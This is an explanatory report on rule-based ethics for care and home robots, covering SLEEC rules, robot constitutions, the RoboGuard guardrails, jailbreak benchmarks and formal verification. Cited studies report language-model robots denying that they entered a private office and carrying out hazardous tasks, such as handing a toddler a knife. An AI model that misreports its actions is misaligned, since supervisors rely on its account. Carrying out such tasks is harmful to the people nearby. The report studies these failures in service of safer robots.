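A common vocabulary could also make rules easier to reuse on another robot. IEEE 7007, a standard published in 2021, contains a set of ontologies for ethically driven robots. They formally define concepts in areas such as norms and ethical principles, privacy, accountability and ethical violations. If two teams used these definitions, they could more easily tell whether "consent" meant the same thing in both sets of rules. Each team would still need its own detector, because the standard does not specify how a particular robot should recognise consent.

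Robots can also have different rules on purpose. In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) assume that each user has their own ethical preferences, and have robots negotiate when those preferences differ. For example, two robots might need the same lift, one to bring medicine and the other to take its user to a family visit. In tests, pairs of real robots competing for a resource agreed in just over 73 percent of scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average. Someone has to decide beforehand which robot gives way if they can't agree.

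### Changing rules while the robot is in service

In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) criticize most methods for fixing a robot's ethics at design time, either as rules or as a single ethical theory. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a team may not know a particular user's preferences or the local customs until the robot is deployed.

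A robot can adapt its plan without changing its rules. Ribino and Lodato, of Italy's National Research Council, describe a robot that bumps into someone while collecting a packet from a post office. A norm about apologising now applies, so the robot adds an apology to its plan.

Designers can also prepare different values for different contexts. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a smart home that turns off lights to save electricity. The system gives 1 point for having the lights off and, in the evening, subtracts 10 for poor visibility. Turning off the lights then scores −9, so they stay on. At night, when people are asleep, the system subtracts nothing for poor visibility, so turning off the lights scores 1 and the system turns them off.

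Dennis and colleagues expect users to write some of these values themselves, possibly while the system is running, and a user's choice can make the system unsafe. In another of their examples, the residents' safety is worth 50 points and waking them at night carries a penalty of 1, so the system would wake them for a fire. If a resident who hates being woken raised the penalty to 60, waking everyone for a fire would score −10, and the system would let them sleep. Dennis and colleagues therefore use model checking to confirm that every context preserves the most important values.

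Calinescu and colleagues want robots to update their behaviour when they receive new information about norms. They cite a 2025 paper by Partis and others on norm-aware workflow adaptation as work in this direction. They consider it still an open question how a robot would recognise such information and how it could adapt without losing the guarantees that the team established during development. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) proposes a planner that accounts for changing norms.

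With SLEEC@run.time, people revise the rules, check the new model and upload it to the running program, so the robot's other software does not have to change. Robots that learn their behaviour are harder to update. Neufeld (2025) reports in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* that an earlier method for teaching norms to such agents required retraining after every change. The paper's newer method treats each norm as a separate objective and supports updates.

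Calinescu and colleagues recommend training a robot on examples of compliant behaviour and adding guardrails that check its actions at run time. Developers can update the guardrails without fully retraining the robot. But a robot trained under the old rules may keep proposing actions that the new guardrails block, so developers should track how often this happens.

### A small repair that goes wrong

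The rule about tiredness shows why even a simple change needs new checks. Suppose that a nurse asks the team to add an exception: if the patient's glucose is low, suspend the session and alert the nurse. The rule already has an exception for patients who prefer silence, so the new one can go before or after it. With the nested reading that SLEEC@run.time uses, neither position works:

| Patient who complains of tiredness | New exception placed last | New exception placed first | What the nurse wants |
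|---|---|---|---|
| Low glucose, no preference for silence | Encourage | Alert the nurse | Alert the nurse |
| Low glucose, prefers silence | Alert the nurse | Do nothing | Alert the nurse |
| Normal glucose, prefers silence | Do nothing | Encourage | Do nothing |

The team needs to add a separate rule for tired patients with low glucose and limit the existing rule to patients with normal glucose. A conflict check might miss the mistake, because each faulty version gives the robot one clear instruction in every case. Feng and colleagues' tool could find it if someone described the concern that the robot might encourage a tired patient with low glucose. The existing 750 tests would not help if the team regenerated the expected answers from the faulty rule.

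### Who may change a rule, and what to check again

De Sanctis and colleagues assign SLEEC experts to write and revise the rules, and an administrator to configure the system. A hospital would still have to decide who can authorise a new version, because whoever controls the upload determines how the robot treats patients.

It is less clear how much say individual patients should have. De Sanctis and colleagues hold in their drone paper that SLEEC rules express socially recognised values, not one user's preferences, but suggest in the rehabilitation paper that rules could be updated to suit individual users. The two positions are compatible if the shared rules contain conditions that each patient can set, such as "prefers to exercise in silence". The group that wrote the rules would still decide how the robot responds to each setting.

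*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* gives users more direct control over how a robot moves around them. A language model turns their everyday-language feedback into rules in an updatable memory, and the robot adjusts its navigation without retraining. This seems reasonable for preferences such as how much space to leave when passing someone. But a patient's comment should not be enough to rewrite a rule about sharing medical data, because that rule also affects other people's duties.

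How much checking a change needs depends on what it affects. A reasonable division of responsibility for the rehabilitation robot would be:

| Change | Who approves it | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A patient no longer minds an open door | The patient | That the robot has recorded the new preference |
| "Too warm" starts at 24 °C instead of 26 °C | Clinical staff | The temperature sensor, and any other rules that use temperature |
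| A new exception uses existing conditions and actions | The group that wrote the rules | The effects on each principle, conflicts across the whole set, and the expected answers in the tests |
| A rule needs a new condition or action | The same group and the robot's engineers | Everything in the row above, plus the new detector or action on the real robot and any privacy problems it creates |
| The same rules move to another robot | The new robot's engineers and the people it will serve | Every detector and action, and whether the rules suit the new setting |

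*Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) lists keeping robots compliant with norms as conditions change as an open challenge, and calls for methods that can provide assurance after a robot adapts. Until such methods exist, a cautious team could let the robot switch only between rule sets that people have checked, and treat any other change as a new release.

Sometimes staff cannot wait for a new release. Calinescu and colleagues allow temporary overrides of a guardrail, for example when an emergency protocol changes. An override should have an end time and leave a record of who ordered it. Arkin's design required two people to overrule the governor, which may be too slow in a medical emergency.

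The team also has to decide what happens to obligations already under way. Suppose the robot has five minutes to wake a patient for a meal before it must alert the nurse, and a new rule set arrives after three minutes. If the upload clears the timer, the nurse may never get the alert. The simplest safeguard is to switch rules only when no obligations are pending, or to have the robot finish any pending ones under the old rules first.

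## What changes when a language model plans the robot's actions?

The rehabilitation robot can do only the tasks its developers programmed, so people could review those tasks and write nine rules. A robot whose actions are planned by a language model has no fixed list of tasks to review. A person can ask it for almost anything in ordinary words, and it works out a series of actions that nobody wrote down.

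### From an instruction to a movement

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions or write a plan. A *vision-language model* also accepts images. A *vision-language-action model* turns words and camera images into commands for a robot's motors.

Gemini Robotics 2, which the AI laboratory Google DeepMind released in July 2026, uses both kinds of vision model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives the example of asking a humanoid to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. The action model controls the robot's whole body, including the fingers.

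For a longer job, such as tidying a room, a planning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 directs the action model. Google DeepMind (2026) built the planner on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its general-purpose models. The planner repeats a cycle:

1. It takes in the person's request and the camera view, and works out which steps the job needs.
2. It gives the next step to the action model, which moves the robot.
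3. It checks the camera view to see whether the step worked, and tries again if not.

A job can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Other robots have no action model, and their planner instead writes calls to functions that engineers have already programmed, such as goto(kitchen).

When a language model plans with calls like goto(kitchen), software can check each call against a rule before the robot moves, because the call names an action and a place. An action model outputs a stream of motor commands, which name neither, so engineers have to apply most ethical constraints earlier, to the request or to the planner's steps.

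### Why a fixed list of triggers falls short

A SLEEC rule can mention only events and conditions that someone has defined. This worked for the ALMI cooking robot, whose rules refer to mealtimes, smoke alarms and falls. But a home robot that could hand any of 200 objects to any of five people would have 1,000 possible handovers, before considering whether a drink is hot or the person is allergic to a food.

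*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) gives the example of a hot cup of coffee, which a robot should not hand to a child. A rule writer can easily prohibit that, but would also have to think of glass vases, bleach and peanuts. The rule "Never hand a child anything that could hurt them" covers them all, but no sensor can detect whether an object could hurt a child. A language model has learned from text that hot coffee scalds and bleach is poisonous, so it can often make that judgement.

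The older kind of rule still works for situations people have foreseen. When a smoke alarm goes off, the robot must make the same call for help whether a language model or a hand-written program planned its actions.

### Robot constitutions

A *robot constitution* is a set of rules in ordinary language that engineers give to the model along with its instructions. The idea comes from Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024), a system that directed many robots at once to collect training data. A model proposed tasks suited to each robot's surroundings. The system then had a model check the proposals against the constitution, so that the robots could skip any that broke a rule.

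Some rules in that constitution were about safety, such as not handling sharp objects and not attempting tasks that involve people or animals. Others were about the robot's physical limits, such as not attempting tasks that need two arms, because it had only one.

The ban on sharp objects did little to limit the robot's usefulness in this setting, because a robot collecting data could pick up a sponge instead of a knife, but in a kitchen the same rule would stop a robot from chopping an onion. The evaluation also focused on how varied and useful the collected data was, so it is weak evidence of how well a constitution would protect people in a home.

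*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested constitutions more directly. *Semantic safety* depends on what objects and situations mean, whereas conventional robot safety is mostly about speed, force and collisions. The researchers built ASIMOV, a set of tests in which a model judges whether an action is acceptable, drawing partly on hospital injury reports. They also had models write constitutions from real-world examples.

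A further step, *auto-amending*, improves a constitution automatically. One version uses counterfactuals, which are imagined changes to a situation that could make a rule lead to the wrong action. Suppose a rule prohibits handing anyone a knife. A model might imagine a cook who asks for one, and change the rule to "do not hand a sharp object to someone who cannot use it safely". According to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, amendments tend to make constitutions more general and can improve rules written by people as well as by models.

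With a generated constitution, the model agreed with people's judgements in up to 84.3 percent of cases, more than with human-written constitutions or with none.

Auto-amending resembles how Townsend and colleagues looked for concerns about the curtain rule and added defeaters, but it can cover far more situations than a group of people could discuss. But an amendment can settle an ethical question that nobody has discussed, such as whether, in the knife example, a person with mild dementia counts as able to use a knife safely. A team should therefore review amendments as carefully as rules written by hand.

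### Knowing a rule and applying it

A constitution helps only if the model can recognise when a rule applies to the scene. Jindal and colleagues tested this in ASIMOV-2.0, a later set of tests that uses images and videos. In one task, the model is told that its gripper is a simple clamp, which cannot lift an object that would rotate out of it. The model must then mark a safe place to grip the object in a picture. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models of 2025, all chose unsafe places in one such example. On tasks that combined the robot's physical limits, physics and visual evidence, every model broke the stated constraint at least 30 percent of the time.

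Models did better when they reasoned for longer before answering, and smaller, faster models generally did worse. This is a problem for robots, which often need quick answers. For example, a correct warning about hot coffee is useless if it comes after a child has picked up the cup. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, point out that a robot has to reason at the speed of the physical world.

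*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always gave good answers to the written questions, but often misunderstood the robot's surroundings when they controlled it. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the results do not show how often such failures would happen in a real home.

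In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 knew or suspected that it had entered a private office but denied it in 62 of 100 simulations. A supervisor who was not watching a semi-autonomous robot depends on the robot's account. Mission orders for underwater vehicles also rely on truthful reports. A team that uses a language model should record the robot's position separately so a supervisor can check the model's report against the record.

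### RoboGuard: rules that adapt to the scene

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, combine rules in ordinary language with a formal check. Their system, RoboGuard, sits between a language-model planner and the robot. Before deployment, a designer gives it general rules and a list of the robot's functions. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

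While the robot runs, RoboGuard works in two stages. In the first, a separate *trusted model* turns the general rules into temporal-logic formulas for the robot's current surroundings. It uses a map of places, the routes between them, and the objects and people the robot has detected. It never receives the user's instructions, so nothing a user writes can make it relax a rule. In the tests, the planner and the trusted model were both versions of GPT-4o, so the protection came from separating them, not from using a more capable model.

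Suppose that a nurse in the rehabilitation centre asks a wheeled robot to find a missing walking frame. The robot's map contains a gym, a lounge, a changing room with a person in it, and a plant room with exposed wiring. The trusted model goes through the three rules. Under the privacy rule, the robot must stay out of the changing room, and under the rule about hazards, it must stay out of the plant room. The rule about physical harm adds nothing here. The combined formula is:

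always ( ¬goto(changing room) ∧ ¬goto(plant room) )

Meanwhile the planner, which knows only that it has to find the frame, proposes visiting three rooms. The second stage runs this plan through an *automaton*, a diagram of safe and unsafe states that software builds from the formula:

| Step of the plan | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| goto(gym) | Safe |
| goto(changing room) | Unsafe |
| goto(lounge) | Still unsafe, because the plan has already broken the formula |

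The plan ends in an unsafe state, so RoboGuard rejects it. The closest plan that obeys the safety formula visits the gym and then the lounge. Ravichandran and colleagues say this stage is meant to follow the original plan as far as safety allows. But the algorithm in their paper only accepts or rejects the plan as a whole. When it rejects a plan, it returns only the safety formula and doesn't remove the unsafe step, so something else has to produce the shorter plan.

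When the person leaves the changing room, the robot updates its map and the trusted model can drop the restriction. Nobody had to write a rule about changing rooms or decide in advance when one is private. Constraints also changed with the map in a trial on a real wheeled robot. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard added no constraint, but when the robot detected a person, RoboGuard generated a formula that kept the robot away from them.

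In tests with harmful requests, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from over 92 percent to below 3 percent, and it blocked none of the safe tasks.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage's result obeys the formula whatever the planner proposes. The remaining failures therefore come from formulas that are missing or wrong. In some tests, for example, the trusted model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Without step-by-step reasoning, the share of unsafe plans that got through in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent.

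The proof also assumes that the map is correct. If the robot fails to detect the person in the changing room, the formula will not include that room and the plan will pass. The three rules are all prohibitions, which a robot can obey by standing still. If the person in the changing room has fallen, standing still in the corridor is the wrong response, so a care robot would also need a rule requiring it to call for help.

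### What robot makers do now

Google DeepMind combines a constitution with other safeguards. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes three groups of safeguards: semantic, physical and operational. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese because each has holes, but a hazard must pass through all of them to cause an accident.

The semantic layer is the model's judgement. In one example, a model analyses a video of a child near an electrical socket, identifies the risk of a shock and estimates the last moment at which someone could intervene. The models should also stop the robot when a person enters its area. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is better than its predecessors at this and at following safety constraints. But the company warned that, in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, stopping for people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

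Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* therefore recommends placing the action model between two other components. A reasoning model above it judges whether a task is safe, and controllers below it, built for the particular robot, prevent collisions and limit force. If the reasoning model runs in a distant data centre, a robot without a connection may be unable to use it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes an action model that runs on the robot and is based on Gemma, the company's family of smaller models. Engineers could also put a small reasoning model on the robot, but it may lack some of the safety judgement that larger models have.

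The company also extended the ASIMOV tests in July 2026 with ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks whether a planning model refuses to make unsafe calls to the action model, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Testing whether the model asks for help is close to Zilberstein's demand that a semi-autonomous system plan with human help in mind.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model of that name, released in November, as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a further test that measures resistance to deliberate misuse, and reported 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Argon is a different model, which the company used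 to speed up the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5, and the company did not say that the 99.5 percent figure came from the new test. The figure therefore does not establish how well a robot running Gemini Robotics 2.5 would resist misuse.

Even a high success rate can leave many errors. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calculates that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, 99 percent of them as intended, would make 100 mistakes a day. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked and packed parts with 96 percent success, so about one operation in 25 failed. Dropping a car part is usually just a nuisance, but a robot that lifts patients could seriously injure someone by dropping them.

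Tests by other groups suggest that a model's own judgement is a weak safeguard. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI models controlled real robot arms and received five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time. Trials without a refusal did not all cause harm, since a model can fail at a task it attempts.

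*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with physical robots. Depending on the task, the model had to refuse, choose a safer plan, or respond to a hazard that appeared while the robot was working. The models generally caused harm at high rates.

LEASH adds three checks, run by a separate decision model. The first examines the task, the second each action, and the third any step the robot could not undo, such as pouring out a liquid. The planner and all three checks use the same written safety policy. Huang found that LEASH reduced harm with all six models, largely preserved their ability to complete tasks, and added little delay. But any gap in the policy affects both the planner and the checks. If the policy omits privacy, the planner may open the curtains while the user is undressed, and the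 checks would have no written rule for blocking it.

### Constitutions and formal rules compared

Constitutions are most useful in situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose a visitor asks a robot to put a pot of hot tea on a shelf above a sleeping baby. A rule writer is unlikely to have defined an event for this, but a model instructed not to put people at risk may well infer that the pot could fall. Constitutions can also avoid the errors that come from applying formal rules literally, as with ALMI's original rule about falls. A language model instructed to "respect people's refusals" would probably not treat silence after a fall as a refusal.

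Formal rules work better for duties that have a trigger and a deadline. For the ALMI robot's fire rule, a simple program can wait for the alarm and start a timer. Engineers could put the same rule in a constitution, but a model applies a constitution only when prompted to decide what to do. If the robot is idle when the alarm goes off, another program still has to detect the alarm and alert the model.

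Formal rules are also more predictable than a constitution, because a rule program like De Sanctis and colleagues' gives the same answer whenever the conditions are the same. A constitution's effect depends on the model that applies it, and can change when a developer replaces that model, even if the text stays the same. A constitution is easy to copy to another robot, but that robot's model may interpret "private" or "at risk" differently.

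Formal rules and constitutions differ most in how people can check them. Software such as Feng and colleagues' solver can search formal rules for faults, but no comparable tool can search a constitution for every conflict, because its terms have no exact meaning. "Respect privacy" and "help anyone in danger" look compatible until someone falls in a changing room and the model has to decide which matters more. A team can test how the model handles such conflicts, but only in the cases it thinks of or generates. A patient or nurse can read a constitution without training and object to a rule they dislike, although they cannot tell from the text how the model will apply it.

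RoboGuard is a partial compromise. Software can check a plan against its formula exactly, but a language model writes the formula while the robot is working, so no one can approve it beforehand. Engineers could save each formula with the map that produced it and later review whether the model interpreted the rules sensibly. This is easier than reviewing a model's reasoning about a whole plan, because the reviewer only has to judge whether a constraint such as "stay out of the changing room" is a sensible reading of the privacy rule in that situation.

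For a care robot, it seems best to use formal rules for serious situations that people can name and detect, such as falls, fires and critical medicines, and to have the language model follow a constitution for everything else. The team must then decide which takes priority when the two conflict. If a patient falls in the changing room, a formal rule may require a call for help while the constitution leads the model to withhold any report about someone undressed. The call should go through, so the model must not be able to block the program that makes it.

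## How can anyone verify that the robot obeys?

A hospital that relies on a robot to call for help after a fall needs evidence that it will make the call. "The robot obeys its rules" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: the part that makes decisions chooses the right action, given what it believes | Model checking of that part | Its beliefs, and everything else in the robot |
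| Design: the planned behaviour, including its timing, obeys the rules | Conformance checking of a model of the design | The finished robot may differ from the model |
| Behaviour: the physical robot obeys the rules around real people | Simulation, field trials, monitors and event recorders | Rare situations, and errors that leave no trace |

### Checking the reasoning

A robot's reasoning is easiest to check when it is in a separate component with explicit rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving a robot's high-level decisions to such a component, for example a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent. The agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. It repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, looks for a rule whose conditions match them, and follows that rule. With the rule "if the user has fallen and agrees to a call,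 call support", the agent calls support only if it believes both conditions are true.

To check such an agent, engineers disconnect it from the sensors and use a model checker to supply every possible combination of beliefs. If the agent chooses correctly each time, it will do so wherever the robot is, as long as its beliefs are true. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School did something similar by hand, trying every run of a five-goal mission.

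*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* applied this method to Winfield's consequence engine, which predicts the results of a robot's possible actions. The original engine scored each action with a weighted sum of distances. Distances can take infinitely many values, so no model checker could try them all. The new version instead uses a short list of outcomes: a human or robot falls into a hole or is in a collision.

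The researchers gave the engine four unnamed actions and let any of the four outcomes follow from any action, which makes 65,536 combinations. They proved, for example, that:

always ( (engine selects action 1 ∧ action 1 leaves a human in the hole) → actions 2, 3 and 4 all leave a human in the hole )

They also proved that the engine sends the robot into the hole only if every other action would either send it there too or harm a human.

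The proof covers only cases that the model includes. Winfield's group had suggested scoring a collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10, and the engine adds up everyone's scores. Three people in collisions would score 12, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole to save three others from minor collisions. The check could not reveal this because each action in the model involved at most one human collision. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves it with only harmful ones afterwards.

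### An aircraft looking for somewhere to land

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a BDI agent that chooses between plans in situations an aircraft's designers had not foreseen. A separate planner proposes the plans and labels each one with the ethical principles it would violate. The agent prefers plans that violate less serious principles, and as few of them as possible.

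Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how this works when an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its principles, starting with the most serious, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage itself and not to damage property. It has up to four places to land:

| Landing place | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
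| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

The researchers checked every combination of available places and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft uses the road only when there is no empty field. In a more general check, they replaced the planner with a program that labelled plans at random, and the model checker covered every combination of labels. The agent always chose the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

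Those beliefs include the planner's labels. The field with power lines has the same label as the road, although Dennis and Fisher mention that other aircraft may be on the ground there. Even if one of those aircraft had people on board, the agent would treat the field and the road as equally acceptable, and the proof would still hold.

### A verified ethical layer on real robots

The researchers checked a version of Winfield's engine that they had rewritten in Java, while the robots ran a Python program. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They wrote the decision-making part of a new ethical layer as a BDI agent in Python and built software that automatically converts the agent's rules into a form the model checker can read.

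The layer compares possible tasks using Asimov's laws. It looks first at how far each task would keep the human from danger, then at how close it would bring the robot to a place it has been ordered to go, and finally at the robot's own safety. Suppose that the robot has chosen task 1 over task 2. Bremner and colleagues checked that:

- task 2 would not have kept the human safer;
- if task 1 leaves the robot farther from where it was ordered to go, task 2 would have put the human in more danger;
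- if task 1 puts the robot in more danger, task 2 would have been worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

| Tasks to compare | States in the model | Time to check each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with any results allowed | Too many to finish | Stopped after a week |
| Three, with consistent results only | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

All three properties held in the checks that finished. The difficulty with three tasks came partly from impossible inputs. The model checker could give the agent inputs in which task 1 was safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is then best, so the agent chooses none. Real distances cannot form such a circle, so the researchers excluded these cases.

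Adding a third task made the model about 1,400 times larger. In one of the robot experiments, the layer had to choose among five tasks. The result probably extends to five tasks because the agent compares them in pairs, but the model checker did not verify this.

The experiments, much like Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier trials, used two Nao humanoids in a small arena, one of them playing a human. When the "human" walked towards danger, the robot went to block the way. It had misjudged how long the walk would take, so it arrived from the side instead of standing in the path, but it kept replanning and stopped the "human" in time.

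The proof covers which task the robot chooses, not whether the robot gets there, so it had nothing to do with this success. Bremner and colleagues accept that in an unpredictable world they cannot show that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. The proof also does not check the layer's thresholds. A task counts as safe for the human if it keeps the human beyond a set distance from danger, and the proven properties hold even if that distance is far too low.

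One gap remains because the model checker examined a conversion of the Python rules, not the Python program itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) avoids this by using GWENDOLEN, a BDI language whose model checker works directly on the code the robot will run. The check runs before deployment, so it does not slow the robot. The paper also suggests translating the formal properties into everyday language so that people without formal training can see whether the properties match what they asked for.

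### The smart home that would not evacuate

A system can reason correctly and still follow a bad rule. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that they and their colleagues programmed with the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology. It permits an action with a harmful side effect but forbids using harm as a means to a good result.

The house is dark and on fire, so the house's system should turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. The developers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. The total is 9, so a system that only added up the values would have evacuated the house. But people need light to find their way out, which made the lights a means to their safety. Since the lights had a negative value, the principle forbade turning them on, and the system did not evacuate the house.

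The program had applied the principle correctly, so its reasoning would have passed a check. The developers had missed the problem in a model with only two actions, and at first disagreed about how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which makes it a permitted side effect.

Dennis and Fisher conclude that it is not enough for the people affected to approve a system's values. They recommend also checking scenarios with a known right answer, such as "if there is a fire, the house always evacuates, by day or night". If a system learns its users' values over time, it could rerun these scenarios after each change and warn someone when an answer changes for the worse.

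### Checking a design against the rules

Even a robot that reasons correctly can act too late, for example because it is busy with something else. Engineers have to check the whole design to find such problems. Yaman and colleagues do this with *RoboChart*, a language for drawing a robot's control software as a diagram of states, such as "idle" and "dressing", and the events that move the robot between them. Software translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the notation they also use for SLEEC rules, and the FDR model checker compares the translated diagram with the rules.

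A design *conforms* to a rule if, for every history the design makes possible, the rule allows a history with:

1. the same events, among those the rule mentions, in the same order and at the same times; and
2. the same values for the rule's measures, such as whether the user agrees to a call.

The robot's design can include events that the rules don't mention. An ordinary comparison would reject a robot for fetching pasta because no rule mentions pasta. Calinescu and colleagues add that the rules should not specify how the robot gets its information. For example, a robot can follow a rule about high temperatures without a thermometer if it can get the temperature from another source.

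Their example is the ALMI design in which the robot's current job delayed its call for help after a fall. The rule allows four minutes, and the model checker produced this counterexample:

| Minute | What happens | Time since the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is mealtime and the user is not busy, so the robot tells them | – |
| 1 | The robot starts fetching ingredients, and the user falls | 0 minutes |
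| 4 | The robot abandons the fetching | 3 minutes |
| 6 | The user agrees to a call, and the robot calls for help | 5 minutes |

The robot must call by minute 5. It takes three minutes to give up on fetching the ingredients and another two to make the call. If it gave up immediately and the other steps took the same time, it would call after two minutes. Engineers can therefore see from the counterexample which delay to remove.

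Conformance checking can also find conflicts that checking the rules alone would miss. Yaman and colleagues checked a design for a dressing robot against four rules that did not conflict with each other. The design passed three but failed the fourth, which requires a robot that has abandoned dressing someone to give the user two minutes to agree to another attempt before it calls support. An engineer had added a requirement to call support within one minute of a fall if the user agrees. If the user falls and the robot then abandons the dressing, it must call support within one minute but also wait two minutes before calling.

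In the counterexample, the robot starts dressing the user after the fall, in a room at −2 °C. A model checker considers every sequence the diagram allows, including unlikely ones, so people have to judge whether a counterexample could happen. The temperature here may be unrealistic, but a user could easily fall while the robot is dressing them, so the conflict could occur in practice.

A design that passes verification may still behave badly. The dressing robot that Yaman and colleagues describe opens the curtains after every fall without checking whether the user is dressed. The curtain rule does not cover this because it applies only when someone asks for the curtains to be open. They also write that the robot refuses to open the curtains for a highly distressed user. The rule requires it to open them, yet the design reportedly passed, so either the description is wrong or they checked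 a different diagram. An outside reviewer would therefore need the diagram as well as the result.

FDR can also miss cases because every number in the model needs a finite range. Yaman and colleagues give 0 to 35 as an example, but one of their rules for a firefighting drone has an exception for temperatures above 35 °C, which the checker would never reach with that range. Larger ranges and more detailed diagrams increase the number of states, sometimes beyond what FDR can handle. Yaman and colleagues suggest theorem proving, simulation and testing as alternatives.

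Once a design has passed, existing tools can turn a RoboChart diagram into code for a simulator or a robot, according to Calinescu and colleagues. This avoids some of the errors of hand coding. But engineers still have to connect a term such as "the user agrees" to a microphone and speech recognition, and conformance checking cannot show that they have done this well, because it uses the same value for each measure in both the design and the rule. If the user says no and the robot records a yes, the design and the rule both use the yes, so the design still conforms.

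### From a model to a physical robot

Simulation lets engineers test many more situations than they could stage with people. The results are more reliable the more closely the simulator resembles the place where the robot will work.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* checks the consequence engine both by itself and in a simulated world of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle, a robot and two humans. At each step, each human had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to them, that human never fell in. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because sometimes the hole was between the robot and the human.

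They then calculated how often each result would occur and could compare this with Winfield's earlier experiment on small wheeled robots:

| Result | Calculated from the model | Measured with real robots |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human saved | 100% | About 58% |
| Both humans saved | 28% | 9% |

The simulated robot could reach any square in one step, while a real one often had no time to reach both humans. The "humans" also moved differently in the two versions. The proof about the robot's choices is still valid, but predictions from the model of how many people the robot would save would have been far too high.

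Calinescu and colleagues suggest using *digital twins*, detailed simulations of a particular robot and its surroundings, to get closer to reality. They say researchers still have to work out how to link such simulations formally to the rules.

### How often a perfect rule fails

Many tests of ethical robots leave out perception. The case studies in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), a survey of existing systems, either gathered evidence in very simple ways or used an "oracle" that supplied the facts. Bremner and colleagues' robot did not have to see the "human", which was a second robot, because four cameras around the arena tracked both. De Sanctis and colleagues fed made-up conditions to their program in all 750 of its tests.

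Suppose that a care robot has perfect rules and always follows them, but its detector misses 5 percent of refusals and treats them as agreement. The robot offers to help a patient ten times a day, and the patient refuses twice:

- Refusals the robot overrides per day: 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, or one every ten days
- Share of all offers in which it breaks the rule: 0.1 ÷ 10 = 1 percent
- Chance of at least one breach in 30 days, with 60 refusals: 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95 percent

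The manufacturer could truthfully report that the robot respects the patient's wishes 99 percent of the time, even if it ignores one refusal in 20, or about three a month. The share of refusals it ignores is the better measure of whether it follows the rule, because the rule matters only when the patient says no.

One remedy is for the robot to ask twice and go ahead only if the patient seems to agree both times. If the errors are independent, the robot then misses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of refusals, or one every 200 days. But the errors may well have the same cause. A patient whose speech is slurred after a stroke may be as hard to understand the second time as the first.

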